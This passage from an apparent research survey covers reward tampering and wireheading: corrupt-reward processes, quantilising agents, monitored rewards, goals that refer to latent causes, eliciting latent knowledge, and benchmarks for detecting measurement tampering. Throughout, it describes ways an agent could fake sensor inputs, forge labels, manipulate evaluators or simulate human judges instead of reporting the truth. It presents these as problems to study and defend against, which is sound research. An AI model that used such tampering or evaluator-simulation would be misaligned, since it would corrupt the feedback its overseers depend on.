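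They tested this in a simulation with 20 states, which combined five conditions of the world with four conditions of the sensor. The sensor could be honest, reverse the sign of the reward, always report −3 or always report 3. The agent considered ten utility functions. An ordinary reward agent always chose a state in which the sensor reported 3. The constrained agent recovered C almost exactly from two honest states, and under most settings the constraint permitted only states with an honest sensor. This confirms that the calculation works, but the test is limited because the agent took a single action that put it directly into a state of its choice, and the researchers gave it a correct model of every way the sensor could fail.

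The constraint doesn't exclude every delusion. Suppose the two utility functions in the chess example had equal priors. A sensor that swaps 1 and −1 would then report each value half the time after a loss, matching C, so the constraint would permit the swap and the agent would learn the wrong utility function. With priors of 2/3 and 1/3, the swapped sensor would report 1 after a loss with a probability of 2/3, whereas C gives 1/3. The definition therefore excludes the swap, although Everitt and Hutter say it is permitted. They rely on the agent having no motive for such a swap, and expect it to prefer unaltered reports because altering a signal can never make the signal more informative.

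The ambiguity between the world and the signal also remains if the candidate utility functions include one that values the reported number itself. Every reward the agent observes will fit this function, whether or not the sensor is accurate. If the agent discarded the other candidates, C would predict a reward of 1 from a sensor that always reports 1, and the constraint would permit the tampering. The designer has to leave such functions out or give them a very low prior. In Cohen's terms, this amounts to denying assumption 3.

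### When someone else alters the reports

Everitt and Hutter justify learning from the observed reward as if it were the true one by assuming that the two are equal unless the agent deliberately deludes itself. This assumption excludes deception from outside the agent. They call it natural because people who train agents take it for granted that the agent gets the reward they send, but they acknowledge that their theorem doesn't prevent others from tampering with the reward.

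Without this assumption, the agent can become certain of the wrong utility function. Suppose the robot thinks it 2/3 likely that its owner wants the plant to flower, and 1/3 likely that she is allergic and wants no flowers. She does want flowers, but an intruder has rewired the keypad to swap 1 and 0. The plant flowers, the owner presses 1, and the robot receives 0. If the robot assumes that the report is honest, it becomes certain that she is allergic and cuts off the flowers. She then presses 0 and the robot receives 1, which seems to confirm its belief. No later rating can correct the robot, because it now assigns the true utility function zero probability.

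Including the intruder in the robot's predictions creates a different problem. Suppose B includes a 10% chance that someone has reversed the keypad. B then gives a flowering plant a 63% probability of being rated 1, while C gives it 67%. For a plant without flowers, the probabilities are 37% and 33%. B and C differ in both cases, so the constraint permits neither action.

The robot could instead account for the intruder when it learns. After receiving a 0 for a flowering plant, it would be 82% confident that its owner is allergic. More ratings would not change that confidence, because an allergic owner with a working keypad and a flower lover with a reversed one produce the same ratings. Everitt and Hutter consider an agent with an explicit model of how each state distorts its reward. They think such an agent would probably solve the wireheading problem directly, but fear that the model would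 be too hard to specify in most cases.

### Corrupt-reward decision processes

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) ask what an agent can learn without such a model. In their framework, the corrupt-reward decision process, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function determines the reward the agent observes there. The corruption can have any cause, including tampering by the agent, a software bug, a deceived supervisor or a badly chosen reward rule. In one real case, an agent trained on a boat-racing game got a high score but lost every race because it kept circling a small lagoon and hitting the same targets.

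The framework measures performance by regret, or how much less true reward an agent collects than the best policy for its actual world would. The first result, a "no free lunch" theorem, is that if any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

The factor of one half comes from pairing each world with a mirror image, in which a state with a true reward of x has a true reward of 1 − x instead. Corruption makes the observed rewards the same in both worlds, so the agent can't tell them apart and behaves the same way in both. Suppose that over ten days in the first world, the best policy would collect a true reward of 9, the worst would collect 1, and the agent collects 7. Its regret is 2. In the mirror world, the agent collects 3 and the best policy, which was the worst before, collects 9, so the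 agent's regret is 6. The two regrets always add up to the gap between the best and worst policies, here 8, so at least one of them is half the gap or more.

Learning therefore requires some limit on corruption. Everitt and colleagues assume that certain states are safe, such as those where the agent is back in the laboratory, and that at most q of the other, risky states are corrupt. To make the task easier, they also assume that the agent can reach every state and stay there, and that high true rewards are common. For example, at least half of the risky states must have a true reward of 1/2 or more.

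An ordinary reward agent can do almost as badly as possible, since it may settle in a corrupt state where the observed reward is high but the true reward is 0. An agent that maximises expected true reward, and uses the observed reward only as evidence, can do just as badly. It can't find out which states are corrupt, so it settles on whichever observed reward it considers the best sign of a high true reward, and a corrupt state may produce exactly that reward. For both agents, there are sets of possible worlds in which the long-run regret per step is 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states. This worst-case result doesn't mean that such agents usually fail, but it shows that treating reward as evidence is not enough when the agent doesn't know how the evidence relates to the truth.

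### Checking a report from somewhere else

An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state. If the state is corrupt and the observed reward is too high, the agent has no other source of information about the reward. Everitt and colleagues consider agents that can also learn about a state while they are in other states, which they call decoupled feedback. For example, a house robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward. With decoupled feedback, it could go to the kitchen and ask someone whether it should stand in the shower.

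Consider an example with two states, where every reward is 0 or 1 and the agent knows that at most one state is corrupt. In each state, the agent receives reports about the rewards of both. If both sets of reports give 0 for the first state and 1 for the second, they must be correct, because any other rewards would require both states to be corrupt. If each state reported only its own reward, the agent would see the same 0 and 1 but could rule out only a reward of 1 for the first state and 0 for the second, leaving three of the four possibilities.

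The general theorem requires that the agent can get reports about each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, at most q of the reports can be false, so the majority is right. An agent that maximises expected true reward then learns the true rewards, and its regret per step falls to zero in the long run.

Some ways of learning what people value meet this condition more easily than others. An agent that learns from stories can hear about almost any situation from almost anywhere. One that gets careful human evaluations in the laboratory has a safe source. An agent that infers people's goals from their actions learns mainly about situations close to its own, so it may not get enough independent reports. In one of the paper's examples, an agent in a certain state always sees the human act as if she wanted to stay there. Either she wants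 to stay, or the agent misperceives her actions in that state. Both hypotheses predict the same observations, so the agent relies on its prior, concludes that she wants to stay, and may be wrong forever.

The theorem assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives a report. This makes sense for a faulty sensor, but much less for a deceiver who controls the whole channel, because he can make every report agree. If each report is false 10% of the time, the majority of three independent reports is false only 2.8% of the time. If all three pass through the same compromised keypad, the majority is still false 10% of the time. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that, without a limit on corruption, an agent can't distinguish a world with no corruption from one in which all the reports are corrupt in a consistent way.

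Cohen raises a related objection that applies even when nobody has tampered with the channel. He considers an agent whose supervisors also rate situations that haven't occurred, based on a record of the actions and observations that would lead to them. If the agent's plan secretly sets up a second agent while keeping the observations normal, a supervisor who sees only the record can't be expected to give it a low rating. The agent would then learn that a situation is good if its record would look good to a person. More reports of this kind wouldn't help, because cross-checks work against errors that differ between sources, and these reports would all contain the same mistake.

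### Choosing at random among good options

If the agent has no other sources, it can reduce the damage by choosing at random among the options that score well, instead of seeking the highest observed reward. Jessica Taylor designed this kind of agent, called a quantilising agent. In the version that Everitt and colleagues analyse, the agent explores every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one of them at random and stays there.

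Suppose one of 1,000 states is corrupt. The paper's formula sets δ at 1 − √(1/1,000), or about 0.968. Because high true rewards are common by assumption, the list contains at least 32 states. The agent therefore has at most about a 3% chance of picking the corrupt one, and any other state on the list has a true reward of at least 0.968. Its expected true reward is at least 0.968 × 0.968, or about 0.94 per step, so its regret is at most about 0.06. In general, with q corrupt states out of n, the long-run regret per step is at most 1 − (1 − √(q/n))².

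The agent has to choose at random among outcomes, not just actions. Suppose one action leads to an honest state with a reward just below 1, and 99 others lead to a corrupt state. An agent that sometimes acts at random will almost always end up in the corrupt state when it does. A quantilising agent with a low enough δ sees two acceptable states and goes to each half the time.

Everitt and colleagues compared three kinds of agent on a small grid. Goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9 and empty tiles 0.1. One corrupt tile reported a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the long-run reward of each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Softmax also prefers actions with higher estimates but chooses more randomly. The table gives averages over 100 runs of a million steps each.

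| Agent | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| Softmax | 0.657 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.918 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.926 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.915 | 0.765 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile, but judging by observed rewards alone, it did as well as the quantilising agents. The quantilising agents' true rewards varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 0.32 to 0.39. These averages and deviations are what one would expect if the agents settled on a goal tile in about 75% to 85% of runs and on the corrupt tile in the rest, so quantilising made the bad outcome less likely but no less severe.

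The method also works less well when a larger share of the high-scoring options are corrupt. If the robot has one way to water the plant and fifty videos of green plants it could play to its camera, a random choice among the high-scoring options will nearly always be a video. A deceiver who knows that the agent quantilises can exploit this by creating many corrupt options.

### Rewards that count when the agent cannot see them

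In all of these models the agent receives a number and must decide whether to believe it. Sometimes no number arrives, for example because the owner is on holiday. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi et al., 2024) models such cases as monitored decision processes, which divide the world into an environment and a monitor. The environment produces a reward at each step, and the monitor determines what the agent sees, either a number or a blank, written ⊥. What the monitor shows can depend on its state and on the agent's actions, such as pressing a button to switch it on. Using the monitor can also give the agent a separate positive or negative reward.

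The environment's reward counts towards the agent's total even when the agent sees a blank. Suppose a robot earns an average reward of 0.9 a day for watering a plant, and can ring a bell to make its owner come and rate the plant, which subtracts 0.2 from its reward. If the robot counted a blank as 0, it would ring every day, because 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 is more than 0. If it counts hidden rewards, it rings only until it has learned the average reward for watering, then keeps watering without ringing and earns 0.9 a day without seeing it.

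An ordinary decision process is the special case in which the monitor always shows the true reward and using it carries no penalty. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) distinguishes the framework from the usual models of partial observation, in which the state of the environment is hidden but the reward is not. Hidden rewards also differ from rare ones, because an agent that usually receives a reward of 0 still knows what it received, while a hidden reward could have any value.

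A common way of exploring, in which an agent assumes that unfamiliar options are good until it learns otherwise, fails when the agent sees blanks instead of rewards. Suppose the robot can keep the plant in the kitchen, where the owner always rates it at 0.7, or on the balcony, where it would be worth 0.9 but the robot sees only blanks. An optimistic robot puts the plant on the balcony, sees a blank, learns nothing and does the same the next day. If the balcony were worth only 0.2, it would never find out. To learn the balcony's reward, the robot has to press a button that switches on the monitor there, even if it sees plenty of rewards elsewhere. Pressing the button reduces its total reward by 0.3 and doesn't help the plant. Over ten days, pressing the button once and keeping the plant on the balcony is worth 10 × 0.9 − 0.3 = 8.7, compared with 7 in the kitchen. *Beyond Optimism* has a similar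 example, in which the agent must push a button, a suboptimal action, before it can learn the best policy.

Parisi and colleagues handle blanks by having the agent learn a model of the reward. When the agent sees a number, it updates its estimate for that state and action. When it sees a blank, it uses the estimate instead when computing the value of its actions. In its simplest form, the model is a table with a separate entry for each state and action, so the agent has to see the reward for every entry at least once. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* points out that this requirement restricts the use of such a table.

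If the balcony's button is broken, the robot can't learn the reward there by exploring. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour et al., 2025), the agent pessimistically assumes that any reward it can never see is the lowest possible. The robot would therefore value the balcony at 0 and keep the plant in the kitchen, which guarantees 0.7 a day but gives up the chance of 0.9.

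Permanently hiding the reward from an agent can also be useful, because it removes the incentive to test whether reward comes from the world or from the signal. In Cohen's essay, an agent stops seeing its reward, knows this, and goes on maximising the reward it would have received. It can no longer test which hypothesis is true, so it acts on both, weighted by their probabilities. In the magic box example, it would put a 1 in front of the camera and also try to improve the world. Because reward stays between 0 and 1, neither aim can overwhelm the other. Similarly, the robot could tape down the 1 on its keypad and still water the plant. However, an agent that no longer sees its reward can't use it to correct a mistake about what its owner wants.

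Monitored decision processes do not solve the problem of false reports, because the robot cannot recognise a false number the way it can recognise a blank. If the rewired keypad sends a 0 for a flowering plant, the robot's reward model will record the 0 as true. The robot could treat reports it distrusts as blanks and rely on its earlier estimates, but it would first have to decide which reports to distrust.

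## How a goal can refer to something behind the observations

In the formal models of reward learning, the designer gives the agent a set of states, and the agent has to learn which of them are valuable. The owner of the plant-watering robot cannot provide such a set. She wants the robot to care for the plant, but her ratings, pictures and examples all reach it as data, and the robot has to work out which things in the world they refer to.

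### The apricot on the plate

*Environmental goals*, an article in the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, describes an agent that is supposed to put one apricot on a plate. The agent sees the room through a video camera, and a person presses a reward button whenever she sees an apricot on the plate. As long as she presses it only for real apricots, getting the reward and putting an apricot on the plate are the same task. But the agent can get the reward without putting a real apricot on the plate if it can fool her with easily made fakes, take control of the button, change how a press registers in its input, or take over the reward channel itself.

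The article turns this into an untested toy problem. Variables E₁ to Eₙ describe the environment, and E₁ is 1 when there is an apricot on the plate. The camera image S depends on all of them, and the reward R depends on the environment and the agent's action. At first the designers restrict the agent's actions, for example by keeping every number in its output between 0 and 0.5. Under this restriction only some of the variables change, the others stay at 0, and R always equals E₁. When the designers lift the restriction, the other variables can change too, and some of their values produce a reward without an apricot. The agent can bring about these values more easily than it can make an apricot. An agent trained by standard methods would probably make apricots at first and later switch to the easier sources of reward.

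A solution has to make the agent use its new actions to pursue E₁ more effectively, so stopping the agent from learning isn't enough. The designers must also let the agent interfere with every part of the camera image. If one part always showed the truth about E₁, an agent that cared only about that part would seem to have solved the problem. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* notes that many toy agents are ambiguous in this way, because a goal about states and a goal about observations fit the agent equally well when every state of the environment produces a distinct observation.

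One of the two approaches Arbital proposes is to identify the latent cause, the hidden variable that the reward was supposed to track. This approach assumes that the environment is a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which variables influence which, because statisticians already have methods for inferring hidden causes in such networks. The designers would need a method that picks out E₁ while the agent is still passive and keeps the agent pursuing E₁ once it can interfere with the evidence. The article doesn't supply this method. The data from the passive phase are as ambiguous as those in Cohen's example of the magic box.

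The other approach is to train the agent to avoid tampering. The designers widen its range of actions several times, each time adding an easier way to get a reward without an apricot. The first few times, they also give the agent a signal when a reward was fake. They then switch this signal off, widen the range again, and see whether the agent has learned to avoid fakes in general.

In a remark in the article, the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky says that this approach is probably much closer to something people could try with existing software, but he doubts that it solves the underlying problem. The agent may learn only to avoid one kind of interference itself. If someone else interfered with the button, Yudkowsky would have more hope for an agent that had identified the apricot as its goal. For example, if the plant-watering robot has learned only to leave its owner's keypad alone,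 and an intruder rewires the keypad, the robot can collect false 1s without doing anything it was trained not to do. Yudkowsky still thinks the experiment is worth trying, because in the best case an agent would learn to avoid fakes by identifying causes.

### Teaching an agent what a bridge is

In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski considers how to teach a system to build bridges from examples. The simplest way is to train a classifier on observations to separate pictures of successful bridge-building from everything else. The system can then satisfy the classifier by playing itself a video of a bridge. Its designers can add the video to the training set as a negative example, but they can't anticipate every such trick, especially if the system keeps learning while the classifier stays fixed.

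In Demski's next method, which he calls model-utility learning, the system first learns a model of the world by trying to predict well. A separate classifier learns the goal, taking the state of the model as input instead of the picture. If the system thinks of a new way to fool its camera, the classifier should reject the plan because it doesn't involve building a bridge. The method also still works when the model improves, because the designers can retrain the classifier on the original examples.

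People have to label which examples are bridges, and a good model of the world includes those people and their records. A classifier trained on these labels could therefore learn that "bridge" means "a situation that someone recorded as a bridge in this system's training set". This hypothesis always fits the labels at least as well as the intended meaning.

Suppose people label 1,000 situations and get 1% of them wrong. The intended hypothesis, with a 1% error rate built in, gives these labels a probability of 0.99⁹⁹⁰ × 0.01¹⁰, or about 2⁻⁸¹. The hypothesis about the records gives them a probability of 1, because it also predicts the mistakes. By Bayes' rule, the intended hypothesis would need a prior about 2⁸¹ times as high for the two to end up equally probable, and another 1,000 labels of the same quality would raise this to about 2¹⁶². If nobody made any mistakes, both hypotheses would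 fit perfectly and the choice between them would depend on the prior.

No number of negative examples can refute the hypothesis about the records. If someone labels a video of a bridge "not a bridge", the hypothesis predicts that label. To refute it, the designers would have to give one situation both a positive and a negative label.

An agent with this goal would want its records to contain positively labelled situations. It might build a bridge, but it might also forge the records or manipulate the people who do the labelling. A system that modelled only rivers and steel would avoid this mistake, much like Cohen's chess agent, because its model would contain no people or records.

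Demski's third method has people judge the hypotheses themselves. For instance, the system could describe an imaginary bridge in a world where nobody is around to label anything, and ask people to classify it. People would call it a bridge, whereas the hypothesis about the records implies that it isn't one. Demski isn't sure exactly how the method should work, and it requires the system to explain its learned model in terms that people understand. The method also doesn't rule out the hypothesis that "bridge" means "whatever people would call a bridge if they were shown a description of it", because answers about imaginary bridges are still human judgements.

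### Why a good predictor may leave out the plant

Model-utility learning also assumes, as Hibbard does, that the learned model contains something for the goal to refer to. A model can predict a permanent recording without containing the plant, and it can also leave out the plant when the camera is genuine.

If the agent's hypotheses include the true world, it may be able to narrow them down to that world and any others that would produce the same observations. An agent that is part of the world usually can't count on its hypotheses including the true world, because the world is at least as complex as the agent. All of its hypotheses are then approximations. With experience, the agent comes to favour those that approximate the observations well, but there is no general reason for them to approximate the utility well too.

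Suppose the robot's owner cares about the plant's roots, which have almost no effect on the daily picture. Compared with a model that tracks the roots, a model that ignores them has a program 50 bits shorter but predicts each day's picture 0.001 bits less accurately. An agent that favours short programs will on average prefer the model without roots for 50,000 days, or about 137 years. During that time its predictions will be excellent, but its model will contain nothing that a goal about roots could refer to.

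A designer could try to avoid the problem by writing a separate utility function for each environment hypothesis. Each function could then depend on everything that happens inside its hypothesis, including events the agent never sees, and could give no credit for building a delusion box. But this protects the agent only if the designer has recognised every hypothesis in which such a box is possible. Someone who describes the rescue of a princess as a list of actions and observations may not notice that playing *Super Mario* fits the list too. The designer of a general agent would have to check an unlimited number of programs, most of which no person could interpret.

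### Carrying a utility function into a new model

Even a goal that starts out well defined may lose its meaning when the agent improves its model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states and objects in a model. The paper's example is an agent that uses classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its utility function defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, and the agent can't evaluate its goal until it finds a way to translate the goal into the new model's terms.

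De Blanc proposes to derive the translation from the structure of the two models, each with a finite number of hidden states. In the old model, a table T₀ˣ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state after action x, and a table A₀ gives the probability of each observation in each state. T₁ˣ and A₁ do the same for the new model. The translation φ assigns to each new state a probability distribution over old states. A second function, φ⁻¹, translates from old to new, though it need not exactly reverse φ.

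A good translation lets each model stand in for the other. To predict what action x does in the new model, one can translate the present state into the old model, apply x there, and translate the result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly, and the observations should agree too. De Blanc therefore chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

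Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the states. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states that φ assigns to it.

In de Blanc's test case, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program started from random translations and improved them step by step. The translation below is the best result of ten runs. The last column, which isn't in his paper, applies this translation to a different goal, standing in the second cell from the left.

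| New cell | Corresponding old cell | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is the second cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The right end keeps its value, as expected. The other goal shows that a translation can blur a utility function, because the old model doesn't determine the new middle cell's value.

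De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. It also has trouble with states that the agent can't tell apart. For instance, if the robot believes it is watching the recorded loop, a healthy plant and a sick one have identical tables. A translation that swaps "healthy" and "sick" then reproduces every prediction, so it scores as well as the correct one. A robot that picked it would start to value sick plants. De Blanc requires the translation to ignore the states' labels, which are the only thing that distinguishes the two here.

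### Rewards defined by possible experiments

A designer could avoid translation with a reward that means the same thing in every model. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) develops such a definition, starting from a case in which an agent can't learn to do well. In a version of that case with the robot, there are two taps, one for water and one for bleach, and the robot has no camera and doesn't know which is which. The plant is worth 1 after a day of water and 0 after a day of bleach, and it always recovers. The robot's observations are always blank, so it never finds out which tap to use and averages 0.5 a day, while a robot that knew would get 1.

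One could redefine the reward as the robot's expectation of the hidden reward, given its history. This wouldn't change the expected utility of any plan, but it would conceal the problem. The expected reward is 0.5 whichever tap the robot opens, so by this measure the robot is already doing as well as possible.

Kosoy attributes the failure to a reward that differs between states with no observable difference. She replaces hidden states with "instrumental states", each of which gives the probability of every possible sequence of observations after every sequence of actions. Two hidden states that lead to the same predictions are the same instrumental state, even if a model labels them differently. Any model that makes predictions therefore already determines which instrumental state the agent is in.

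The reward must also treat chance consistently. If one state's predictions are an even mixture of two other states' predictions, no experiment can distinguish it from a coin toss between them, so its reward must be halfway between theirs. Kosoy proves that every continuous reward function of this kind equals the expected score of some experiment, defined as a rule for acting that is certain to stop eventually, together with a bounded score for the history it produces.

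For example, the robot could press a leaf and score 1 if the leaf feels firm. If the leaf feels firm 90% of the time on a healthy plant and 20% of the time on a sick one, the two states have rewards of 0.9 and 0.2. If the plant is equally likely to be healthy or sick, the reward is 0.55. These rewards apply whether or not the robot presses the leaf, which matters because an experiment can spoil what it measures. Kosoy imagines an agent that shapes scrap metal into paperclips inside a closed box. It can open a shutter and look, but this makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins the paperclips. The agent should therefore open the shutter only occasionally, to learn how the machinery works.

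Kosoy's regret bound covers a simpler case in which the agent always sees a label for the state it is in, but has to learn what the label means. She gives the example of a robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight. It can see each ball's colour, but has to weigh some balls to find out which metal is heavier. The bound also assumes finitely many states and actions, a fixed limit on the expected time needed to estimate a reward, and no traps (mistakes that permanently worsen the agent's prospects).

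Under these conditions, the average regret per step approaches zero as the agent gives more weight to the future. If step t has weight γᵗ, then, ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound shrinks as the cube root of 1 − γ, whereas the corresponding bound for visible rewards shrinks as the square root. Making 1 − γ a thousand times smaller therefore divides the bound by about 10 for a hidden reward and about 32 for a visible one. Both are upper bounds, so this doesn't prove that hidden rewards are slower to learn. Kosoy left environments with hidden states to later work, so the result doesn't cover a robot that is unsure whether its camera is showing it the plant.

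A reward on instrumental states can't express a preference between states that no experiment could tell apart. If a recording permanently replaces the robot's camera feed, and the plant affects nothing else the robot can sense, then a living plant and a dead one correspond to the same instrumental state and must have the same reward. Kosoy compares such a preference to caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose condition makes no difference to anything in the world. The comparison is less convincing for the plant, because its owner can see whether it is alive even if the robot can't.

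If the recording can be removed, the reward depends on which experiment the designer chooses. "Look at the picture" gives a high reward to a dead plant behind a screen. "Take away anything in front of the lens, then look" doesn't, but the designer has to think of the screen first, and also has to anticipate a recording spliced into the cable. Defining reward this way solves the problem of labels, but the designer still has to deal with spoofed inputs.

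The agent's own death causes a related difficulty. Kosoy considers a bodyguard robot that can save someone's life only by blocking a bullet with its body. If the robot receives the same blank observation forever after it dies, all its deaths are the same instrumental state, and the reward can't depend on whether the person survived. Kosoy suggests that an outside adviser could tell the agent when to accept destruction. She thinks one could plausibly prove a learning result for such an agent, but she doesn't prove one.

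### Asking the predictor about its camera

A learned model may already contain the fact that its designers care about. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train the model to report that fact. They imagine an AI that operates a vault's security system to protect a diamond. A predictor uses past images from the vault's camera to predict what the camera will show if the AI carries out a given plan. People rate such videos, and the AI searches for plans whose predicted videos look good to them. But a complicated plan might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would still look fine.

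More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on them. A sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool all the sensors at once, and they consider it dangerous to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it. They would rather use the information inside the predictor. If it predicts a picture of a diamond because someone will tamper with the camera, its calculations must represent the tampering somewhere.

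Their simplest proposal adds a "reporter" to the predictor, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The designers train it on situations that people fully understand and hope that it will also answer honestly in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce:

- The **direct translator** converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and reports whether that point lies inside the vault.
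- The **human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from the video and the plan. If the plan fools people, its answer is wrong.

In the training cases, people always reach the right conclusion, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss. If people sometimes made mistakes, the human simulator would have the lower loss because it would reproduce them. It also fits people's answers about made-up bridges, because it always predicts what a person would say. Christiano and colleagues look for training methods that work in every case they can think of, so they count the mere possibility of a human simulator against a method. They don't show that training would usually produce one.

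*ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of this work, describes the central difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. This resembles de Blanc's problem, except that nobody has written down either model.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves limits on what feedback can guarantee. The paper calls an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable. A sufficiently capable agent with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. This suggests rewarding true answers to get honest ones, but the evaluator who gives the rewards can judge answers only by what she observes.

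Friedl and colleagues give the example of an agent that labels computer code as correct or incorrect. An engineer supplies the training labels, all of which are right. The agent could learn to predict whether the code is correct or whether the engineer would call it correct. The two policies perform equally well during training, but they give different labels later, when the agent sees code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator would be wrong in any situation outside training, a training method that does not distinguish between equally capable agents may produce the one that simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator also makes mistakes during training, and the agent can learn their pattern, every fully capable agent will simulate the evaluator.

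When the evaluator makes no training mistakes, the theorem shows that dishonesty is possible but doesn't estimate how often it would happen. It also assumes that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so it leaves out the problem of translating between different sets of variables.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model under many levels of oversight quality, with the level included in the input. When using the model, developers would set the level to that of an ideal evaluator. But no training example can come from an ideal evaluator, so a model that interprets this setting as a request for the truth could behave the same throughout training as one that interprets it as a request to satisfy the best evaluator it was trained with.

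### Tests of tampering detection

Friedl and colleagues' theorem applies to methods that judge an agent only by its behaviour, so a method that examines its internal calculations might do better. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* aims to distinguish cases where the predictor expects the diamond to stay in the vault from cases where it expects someone to tamper with the cameras.

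*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets for testing such methods. Each example comes with several yes-or-no measurements of whether some outcome occurred. In the trusted examples, the measurements are always right. In the untrusted ones, they may all be positive even though the outcome didn't occur, which Roger and colleagues call a fake positive. A detector has to separate fake positives from real ones without true labels for the untrusted examples.

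| Dataset | What the measurements check | Example of a fake positive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | The shine, hardness and printed description of a vault's contents in a short program | The program removes the diamond and overwrites the code that prints the description | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | What an auditor would find about a company's bank balance | An AI in the story forges the bank's website | The best technique is far from perfect |
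| Text properties | Whether a rewritten text contains three features | Other instructions add similar features | The best technique beats the baselines but stays well below the ceiling |
| Function correctness | Whether a piece of code passes its tests | Wrong code passes every test | No technique significantly closes the gap between the baselines and the ceiling |

Roger and colleagues scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5. The ceiling is the score of a detector trained on the true labels. Their descriptions of the diamond result are inconsistent, since they say in one place that four techniques came close to the ceiling and in another that none did.

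The technique that did best on the stories looks for evidence of failed tampering. If two measurements show the diamond is there and one shows it isn't, something has probably gone wrong with at least one of them. Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, to separate examples with conflicting measurements from trusted ones. They hoped the probe would also detect successful tampering, where all the measurements agree. This requires successful and failed tampering to produce similar activations. In the text and function datasets, failed attempts leave no strong evidence, which Roger and colleagues consider unrealistic.

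Another of their techniques removes from the activations the direction that best indicates whether all the measurements are positive, then trains a probe on the trusted examples. Since all the measurements are positive for both real and fake positives, a probe that can't use this direction may have to rely on the outcome itself.

Detectors trained only on trusted examples can fail badly. On the stories, some scored well below 0.5, meaning they tended to rank fakes above real successes. The tests also have an important limitation: no AI had learned to tamper with its measurements to get a reward. Roger and colleagues created the discrepancies by hand or by prompting GPT-4.

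Related tests from 2025 and 2026 examine whether activations reveal information that a language model has but doesn't state. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), one model has learned that its user is female but, when asked, replies that it has no information about the user's gender. During this reply, its activations contain strong signals for "female". One way to find them is to convert the activations from a middle layer into word probabilities, as though that layer were the model's last. This is useful when the secret is a single common word, but the fact that a particular plan will tamper with a camera may not have such a simple form.

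*MechELK* (2026) also checks whether the internal features it finds cause the model to express its knowledge. It reports an average accuracy of 84.7% in eliciting knowledge, compared with 78.5% for CCS, an earlier method that finds a truth-related direction without labels, and 75.6% for an ordinary probe. On Llama-3-8B, its detection rate was 91.4% and its false-positive rate 12.7%. These results are not for camera tampering, but if the same rates applied and one plan in 100 involved tampering, only about 7% of the detector's alarms would be genuine.

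*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) adapts the Concealed Information Test, which identifies guilty knowledge in a suspect without a confession. The method reads a recognition signal from a model's activations, and it recovered concealed knowledge across several models and forms of concealment. After developers removed the knowledge through "unlearning", the signal fell to the level for items the model had never learned. Pushing the activations along the recognition direction also changed the model's answers, which suggests that the signal helps produce them.

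Being able to distinguish hidden knowledge from absent knowledge would also matter for the vault. If a detector finds no sign of tampering, the camera may be working, or the predictor may not represent the tampering. Similarly, a predictor that loses almost no accuracy by ignoring a plant's roots might not represent them, and in that case no probe of its activations would reveal that the roots were dying.

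## How suspicion of false inputs should change choice

Even if no detector can determine whether its camera is genuine, the plant-watering robot still has to act on its evidence. After 44 green pictures in a row, it assigns a 51% probability to the pictures coming from the recorded loop. This suspicion should change how much the robot values a green picture, and may also change what it does next.

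### Revaluing a green picture

To value an experience that may be false, an agent can work out what the experience would be worth under each environment hypothesis, then average the results, weighting each by its probability given the history h:

value of the experience = Σ_q P(q | h) · (its value if q is true)

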